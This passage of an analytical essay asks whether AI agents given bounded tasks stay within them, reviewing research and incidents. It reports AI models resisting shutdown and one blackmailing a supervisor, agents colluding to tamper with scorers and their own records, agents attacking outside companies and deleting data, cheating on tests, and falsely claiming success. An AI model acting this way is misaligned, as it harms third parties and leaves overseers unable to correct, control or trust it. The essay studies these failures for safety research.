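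| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

A few rounds of experience more than cancelled the effect of the training. But the habit the models lost was the one that took more work, so they drifted towards doing too little. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, groups of eight models could profit by colluding. Training reduced collusion at first, but it rose again over the rounds if only a few colluders were needed to succeed. If most of the group was needed, early failures discouraged it. These models seem to follow whatever has recently worked, which may be more restraint or less.

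### Whether restraint is a surface patch

Freezing a model protects it from further training only until its developer trains the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even real laziness, as opposed to lazy-sounding talk, would be a "surface patch" that wouldn't last as developers pushed the AI to solve much harder problems.

Further training could erode a limit that makes an AI less successful. Suppose an AI solves 60% of its training problems when it keeps to an effort limit and 90% when it ignores the limit. At first it ignores the limit one time in ten. If each round of training multiplies the odds of an approach in proportion to its success, the odds of ignoring the limit grow by half each round, and after ten rounds the AI ignores it more than 85% of the time. If both approaches solve 90% of the problems, training doesn't change how often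 the AI ignores the limit. On this model, restraint disappears when it lowers the success rate and nothing rewards it, so developers could preserve it by continuing to penalize excess effort. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this fix to fail, because they think a planner that pushes without limit has a simpler structure.

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process that could remove a limit even if breaking it earned no reward. Ngo thinks agents tend to reinterpret their values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A child who likes to win games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements. An AI that had learned to value curiosity, extra tools and spare resources might come to value power over the world. This simplification could drop details such as the limits on each original value.

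Ngo also describes forces that work against this. Agents have some tendency to keep their existing values, and he expects this tendency to be stronger in early AGIs than in people, because the AGIs' larger networks have less need to simplify. Values can also become narrower. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if it is trained further in settings where money is the only resource. He doubts that simplification would go as far as producing a paperclip maximiser, partly because a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has.

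That last point weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about simplicity. A language model is trained on many accounts of people finishing a job and going home, so "do what was asked, then stop" may be a simple value for it. Many separate limits would then be special cases of that value, and systematisation could strengthen them. Ngo lists "doing what the human would have wanted" as one possible result of systematisation. His account relies mostly on analogies with people and the history of science, so it explains how limits might change but not in which direction.

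### Tests of further training

Experiments on other kinds of restraint give mixed results. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after harmless training in reasoning, models can reason their way around their own safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also reports that reasoning training can make models less safe, but it presents a repair in which the model generates its own examples of safe reasoning and then trains on them. The loss of safety may be partly because some safety training is very shallow. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that the effect of safety training can be concentrated in the first few words of a response.

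By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can preserve a model's safeguards when a program can check whether its answers are right. This fits the simple model above, because refusing to help with a crime doesn't make a model worse at algebra. A limit on effort is different, because trying harder often helps with a difficult problem.

Earlier training can also reduce the effects of later training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI rewarded models for wrong answers in a narrow field, which made them misbehave much more widely. Models with safety training changed substantially less than models trained only to be helpful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, cites evidence that language models resist further training and return to earlier tendencies. If so, limits that a model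 learns early may last longer than limits that developers add at the end.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on fictional stories about AIs that choose to behave well, before training it to reason. The effects lasted through the reasoning training in multiple-choice tests and in chat, but not consistently when the model acted as an agent, where an effort limit would matter most. In a later OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements spread to areas outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would survive months of training for something else.

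### The missing experiment

These experiments measure refusals, good conduct or loyalty to an instruction, so none of them directly tests Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about laziness, which concerns how hard an AI tries. They also don't give a satisficer the chance to become a maximiser.

For a direct test, researchers could train a model to stop when a result is good enough, leave spare resources unused and start no helpers without permission. After checking that it did this on unfamiliar tasks, they would give three copies further training on increasingly hard problems:

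- The first copy's problems are all solvable within the limits, and it earns rewards only for success.
- The second copy also earns rewards only for success, but exceeding the limits helps.
- The third copy has the same problems as the second and pays a penalty for excess effort.

If only the second copy lost its restraint, the cause would be an ordinary incentive, and developers could preserve the limit by continuing to penalise excess. If the first and third copies lost it too, Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction would gain strong support. The researchers would also have to let each copy edit its own instructions and start other copies, and count the work done by all of them, because a model might limit its own work while starting an unlimited copy to do more. Repeating the test with more capable models would show whether restraint gets harder to preserve as ability grows, though it couldn't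 settle what a superintelligence would do.

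## Do today's models stay within the tasks they are given?

Without an experiment like that, the best evidence about restraint comes from observing models on limited tasks. When a model oversteps, it may be pursuing a bounded task by excessive means, as the broomstick did. It may put a high score ahead of the task because training rewarded high scores. It may have misunderstood what its instructions allowed. Or it may have a lasting goal of its own that the task happens to serve.

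These explanations can overlap, but they predict different behavior. If a model has misunderstood its task, a clear instruction should fix the problem. If it is aiming for a high score, it should focus on whatever does the scoring. A model with a lasting goal should keep that goal from one task to the next, and would have good reason to hide it from people.

### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

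Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they told the model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

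A list of maths problems is a bounded task, yet these models behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being turned off because it can't play once it is off. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and gave them no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 needed stronger wording.

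| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Put shutdown before literally any other instruction | 2% |

Misunderstanding could therefore explain nearly all the resistance of GPT-5 and o3. It seems a poorer explanation for Grok 4, since the middle instruction left little doubt about whether the task or the shutdown should take priority.

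Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that the strengthened instruction was still somewhat ambiguous. To obey it, a model had to keep running the command that triggered the shutdown. When they added an explanation of this to the instruction, three leading models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This second result is evidence against the idea that the models resisted because they wanted to survive, since a model that wanted to keep existing should have resisted more when told this.

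Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in Schlatter's test, that one study of one task is weak evidence, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These points are fair, but the three strongest models usually resisted shutdown unless they were told that shutdown comes first, and few users would think to tell them.

Thorstad also describes a test in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This behavior is harder to attribute to misunderstanding, because a model shouldn't need to be told not to blackmail people. But the threat alone doesn't show the model's motive, since it would have had a reason to make the same threat whether it wanted to finish its work or to survive.

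### A hacking test that some agents could not pass

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in the program it was given to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The task was bounded, and OpenAI meant each of its tens of thousands of agents to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

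The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the weakness in the program they were given couldn't be exploited. Such tasks were in ExploitGym by mistake. This fits the bridge calculation, in which drastic steps were most tempting when the task was going badly.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any of their tasks. They would have passed if they had submitted it, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that got the flag other than by the intended method. They spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check by tampering with the target programs, their own records and the grading. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

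Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared this to students who steal an answer key, then search for surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it out. The agents also behaved like the broomstick. They already had the flag they were seeking, but a remaining doubt about whether it would count was enough to keep them working.

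Misunderstanding explains little of this behaviour. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. OpenAI's published rules also forbid unauthorised hacking. The agents' attention to the scorer suggests that they were pursuing a passing grade more than the task itself, because forging a record of an exploit does nothing to exploit the program.

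An agent that cared only about its own grade would not have done everything these agents did. Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk in order to give the others information about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little working budget left, and reminded one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen its flag. Such agents had less to lose by helping, but that didn't give them a reason to help. Some agents also arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after they had submitted their work and stopped running. METR attributes the wide participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers", and partly to a belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful.

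The agents made less effort to hide from people. In at least a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied, the agent showed a clear interest in tampering with its own record, and about 7% contain small falsifications. But in the cases METR saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. They didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, where they had set out their plans. An agent with a secret long-term goal would probably have been more careful.

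METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI, could not query the internal model mainly responsible, and relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their conclusion about motive is therefore good evidence of what the agents were trying to do that week, but weaker evidence of what the same models would try to do in other situations.

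### Claude models outside the exercise

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. Each model had to retrieve a flag from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

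Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that unclear instructions were partly to blame, although the model almost never questioned its assumption. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task, which suggests that limits on a task are less useful if the agent has no way to give up.

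Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Along the way, it looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an account. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since money was useful even for finding a flag. But the search was brief, and the model returned to its task once it found a free way to register.

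Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but behaved much as before. It dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

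In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures. It now attributes them to reasoning biased towards whatever justifies carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, but the effect faded quickly.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
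| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

If the problem had been a misunderstanding, one reminder should have had a lasting effect. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mostly because it has already started it. The models running the simulated investment fund may have drifted for a similar reason. A user who states a limit once, at the start of a thirty-hour job, may therefore need to repeat it.

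Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. This supports the view that the models used excessive means to complete their assigned tasks, and does so more directly than anything in the OpenAI case. Anthropic was investigating its own models, but it has agreed to an independent inquiry by METR.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

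### How often models overstep

People hear about incidents because something went badly wrong, so incidents can't show how common overstepping is. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

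| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. The gap is also evidence against the idea that overstepping simply grows with ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available.

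The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in hacking tests that had explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, and suggests that training methods substantially affect how often. A configuration mistake had made one test impossible to solve, and during that test a model went onto the open internet and tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from there. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes unauthorised actions online by both companies' models during a UK safety evaluation.

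A low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model at the top of the table, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt.

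*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models cheat because their instructions are unclear. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell by about three-quarters, from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest ones, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

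The result is ambiguous because the warning of automatic failure should reduce cheating both by a model that was confused about the rules and by one that cheated to get a high score. AISI's transcripts are more useful for telling these apart, because in some of them a model considers whether an action would be cheating and then takes it anyway.

Agents copy each other more than confusion or a steady wish for a high score can easily explain. Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which would be odd if they only wanted their work accepted. Imitation seems to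 partly explain the cheating, and it may also partly explain drift in a single agent.

In everyday use, severe cases are less common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe exaggeration of success in about another 2%. One agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then announced it had converted the tests. That agent did less than its task required, so its behavior looks more like an attempt to appear successful than like excessive zeal.

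Users seem to complain more about agents overdoing their assigned tasks than about agents modifying themselves. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 0.7% as self-modification. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who post complaints are not a random sample of users.

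### When there is always more to earn

All these tasks had an end, but some tests give an agent an open-ended goal. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as it can. Anthropic reports that in a business evaluation Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

Anthropic found the same kind of biased reasoning in Mythos 5, whose task was bounded, so bounding the goal evidently doesn't prevent it. But a bound can change how long a model has something to gain by breaking the rules. Suppose honest trading earns a model $5,000 and a price-fixing deal would add $500. If its task is to earn at least $4,000, it gains nothing from the deal. If its task is to earn as much as possible, it gains $500, and would still gain $500 if honest trading earned it $50,000.

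Price-fixing in a business test isn't evidence that a model pursues money for its own sake. The testers chose that goal, and the model might not pursue profit when asked to debug a program.

### Looking for a goal that outlasts the task

Some tendencies persist from one task to the next. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem, where they had no record of anyone else's work to copy. Agents that had seen only an empty record cheated 32% of the time. This looks more like a habit than a goal, since it came from what the agents had recently read and had no apparent aim beyond passing the next test. Larger models also give fairly consistent answers about which outcomes they prefer, but neither METR nor Anthropic describes an agent that left its task to bring about an outcome it preferred.

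A goal of getting high scores is harder to classify. If a model's goal is only a high score on the present task, it ends with the task, as a myopic agent's does. If the goal is high scores in general, it is open-ended and would give the model a lasting reason to control whatever does the scoring. The best evidence for a goal broader than passing one task is the agents that risked their own tasks to help others cheat, though they may equally have learned a habit of cooperating during training. The agents' interest in Hugging Face seems to have been only a means to an end, because it dropped sharply when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer and many of their runs ended.

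*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. METR also judges that agents are far from being able to set up a rogue copy that could withstand a determined effort to shut it down. These limits on present agents are reassuring, but they make the agents' aims harder to infer, because an agent that couldn't keep power would have little reason to seek it even if power were one of its goals.

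Much of the evidence about motives also comes from what models write as they work. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and didn't consistently admit it when asked. If models leave out something as simple as looking up an answer, investigators can't conclude much from not finding a long-term plan there.

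## Will developers and users settle for bounded systems?

Safe designs help only if people choose them over the alternatives. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that general AI might work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. He called such a system a tool because it works out the best action and reports it, whereas an agent would carry it out. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that people would not be content with tools for long.

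### The demand for agents

Gwern's economic argument is mostly about speed. If a person takes up a share h of a job's time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast (Amdahl's law). A trading program that spends half its time waiting for human approval can therefore become at most twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip. Customers also rarely want advice for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach her destination, and would probably rather not drive.

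This is a strong argument for AI that acts without asking, but a weak one for AI with an open-ended objective. A chess program without a human partner still aims only to win the current game, and a self-driving car's job is over when the passenger gets out. Trading is Gwern's own example, and someone who works in high-frequency trading replied that the industry's programs are among the most autonomous in use but are very constrained in what they may do.

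Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from and how long to think. For example, a medical trial that adapts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. But ending a trial early is a small action within a limited task. Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act. But having more options doesn't guarantee the agent's owner a better result, because the agent chooses which one to take.

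Recent AI progress suits bounded tasks fairly well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

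Rohin Shah collected other reasons why people might build goal-directed AI. He was most persuaded by the argument that pursuing a goal is among the few known ways for an AI to find strategies no human would have thought of, as AlphaGo did with its famous move. He was less persuaded by the argument that people will want AI that shares their goals. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Together they would pursue a long-term goal that the AI alone did not have. However, Shah thought a very powerful system might be dangerous even if it planned only one day ahead.

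Yudkowsky and Soares expect commercial pressure to work against bounded systems. In *Aren't AIs just tools?* they observe that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* they argue that no company will sell a lazy AI, since users want it to work hard on their requests and the company wants it to work hard at keeping them engaged. The point about users doesn't count against bounded tasks. A good plumber who works hard until the leak stops and then goes home isn't lazy for not replacing the other pipes. The point about engagement is more troubling, because a company can always use more of its customers' attention.

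People who simply want money are probably the least likely to accept a bounded system. One of Drexler's critics granted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but thought individuals would find enormous value in an agent that earned them money with little supervision. Suppose one agent stops each month once it has earned £5,000. Another earns as much as it can, averaging £6,000 a month, but has a 1% chance each month of breaking the law and causing £150,000 of damage.

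- If the owner has to pay for the damage, the second agent is worth £6,000 − £1,500 = £4,500 a month to him, so he is better off with the first.
- If he has only £20,000 to lose, it is worth £6,000 − £200 = £5,800 to him, so he picks the second.

The appeal of a bounded agent therefore depends partly on who pays for the damage when something goes wrong, and the law can change who that is. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

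### The case that bounded systems are enough

Drexler has written that he knows of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than bounded systems. He reasons that clients want results on time and within budget, and that people can keep making the strategic decisions. After GPT-4 appeared, he acknowledged that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought.

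Some commenters objected that he had overlooked war. They argued that a group of AI services reacts more slowly than a single agent, and that whenever one army automates slightly more than its rival, the rival has a reason to catch up, until both have automated everything. Another commenter replied that armies test weapons before accepting them, and that nobody can be sure a self-modifying system is still the one that passed the test. That is a good reason for an army to refuse self-modifying weapons, but speed is still an advantage. A system can be fast without having an open-ended objective. A missile defense system, for example, can't wait for permission to fire, but its job is over in minutes.

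Others in AI safety think developers should avoid building AI with open-ended goals, whether final or instrumental, even when they can give an AI any goal they like. An obedient AI with unlimited ambitions might impose its owners' values on everybody's future, and most people would probably not share those values. An AI that only had to find a cure for cancer would have much less use for such control. They add that few customers want to take over the world, so bounded systems should have plenty of buyers.

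A single unrestrained system could do great harm if the restrained ones couldn't stop it. One supporter of restraint concedes that stopping it would probably take more restrained systems than ambitious systems with the right values. Restraint is also hard to apply one task at a time. A reader asked whether one AI could write a plan for maximising profit while another carried it out. Each task looks bounded, but together they amount to an AI that maximises profit.

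### Long jobs and endless ones

A long job can still have a definite end. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* describes a complex code migration that Google's engineers and AI agents completed six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Such a project can take months, but it ends once the code has moved. By contrast, a salesman told to win as many customers as he can before lunch has an open-ended objective, even though he pursues it for only one morning.

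Developers can also put limits on an objective that has no natural end. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. There is always some room to go faster, but each run had eight chips and lasted at most eight days.

The jobs that agents can finish are getting longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in January 2026 the best model on METR's software tests succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human expert around five hours. She expected that figure to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra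 can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring the length to about ten work weeks.

Longer jobs may make bounded agents more competitive. An agent that stops when it finishes needs somebody to check the result and set the next task, so by Amdahl's law that person's time limits how much the agent can speed up the work. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the agent waits while the person works.

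| Job | Agent's time | Person's time | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small repair | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1.25 times |
| Week-long project | 40 hours | 4 hours | 1.10 times |
| Large project | 200 hours | 8 hours | 1.04 times |
| The same large project with a faster agent | 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.80 times |

The person's share of the time shrinks as agents take on larger jobs, which leaves less to gain from an agent that never stops, but it grows if agents do the same jobs faster. Checking may also take much longer than the table assumes, particularly if the agent is good at making poor work look finished.

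### How much people still steer

Google's engineers still guide most of what AI does for them. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that people remain involved in AI research and that AI has not significantly accelerated the process as a whole. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that in September, AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of requests to add code to the shared program were fully autonomous, meaning that people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% took three or more rounds, but we can't tell much from this about how much people helped, because three brief corrections count the same as a complete rewrite.

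OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the company's successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still choose the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Even so, the researchers use the agents heavily. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

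These figures seem to support Drexler, since people set the goals and agents carry out limited tasks. However, people may be steering mainly because the agents fail without them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If weakness explains the steering, people will steer less as models improve, and the 88% is weak evidence of what developers would choose if agents could work without them.

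Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But he also said that Google will never fully give up human oversight (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). That promise will be harder to keep if oversight stops improving the product and only slows the company down.

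AI companies have a lot to gain from delegating work to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Even a gain at the lower end would be hard for a company to give up while racing its competitors. But a company can get it by delegating one well-defined task after another, as OpenAI does with what it calls an automated research intern. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, still under human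 supervision. Progress in AI has no end point, so a company that wanted to keep such a system bounded would have to divide the system's work into projects that end.

### What a bound costs

The safety tax, meaning what developers and users give up for safety, could come from making an agent wait for approval, banning some of its methods, or making it stop when the task is done. Gwern's argument about speed is mostly about waiting for approval, and it would apply equally to agents with open-ended or bounded goals.

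Several of the designs already described have been tested. Thornley's shutdown-neutral agents scored well for usefulness, but the measure doesn't count what they lose by choosing shorter runs. Farquhar and colleagues' myopically trained model wrote better programs than the ordinarily trained one. These tests used small models or short tasks, so we can only guess how much the same limits would reduce performance on a month of commercial work.

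OpenAI has published figures from a much larger operation, although they concern security restrictions rather than bounded goals. On August 7 it moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments. Over the following week, its reinforcement learning teams cut their use of computing power for Astra-class models by 59.2% and raised their use of it for other models by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. The loss to research may have been greater, since an experiment on a weaker model isn't always a good substitute. The shift also supports Gwern's point about pressure. When OpenAI restricted one model, its researchers found other uses for the computing power, and any company that restricts only some of its systems should expect work to move to the rest.

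A bound might also save users money. They often complain that agents overdo their tasks, and a customer whose agent rewrites files she never mentioned pays for the extra work and then for undoing it.

To find out what bounding a goal costs, researchers would have to change the bound and nothing else. They could give one model the same commercial jobs under two sets of instructions, for jobs lasting a day, a week and a month. Under one set, the agent stops when the result meets the client's specification. Under the other, it keeps improving the result for as long as it can. Neither version waits for approval, and both have the same forbidden methods. Clients who don't know which version did the work then say what each result is worth to them, and the researchers subtract the cost of computing and of any damage. The tax is

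1 − (net value of the bounded agent's work) / (net value of the other agent's work).

If the bounded agent's result is worth 95 after these costs and the unbounded agent's is worth 100, the tax is 5%. If the unbounded agent turns out to have used another 10 in computing, its result is worth only 90 and the tax becomes about −6%, so the client is better off with the bound.

If the tax from bounding an agent stayed near zero as jobs got longer and models got better, companies would have little commercial reason to prefer open-ended objectives. If it rose from 5% for a day's work to 40% for a month's, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right to expect competition to favour agents that don't stop. The jobs tested would have to include some with no obvious end, such as running a shop, because the tax is likely to be highest for those. AI companies could also get a rough answer by counting in their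 own records how many customers remove a budget or deadline when the software lets them.
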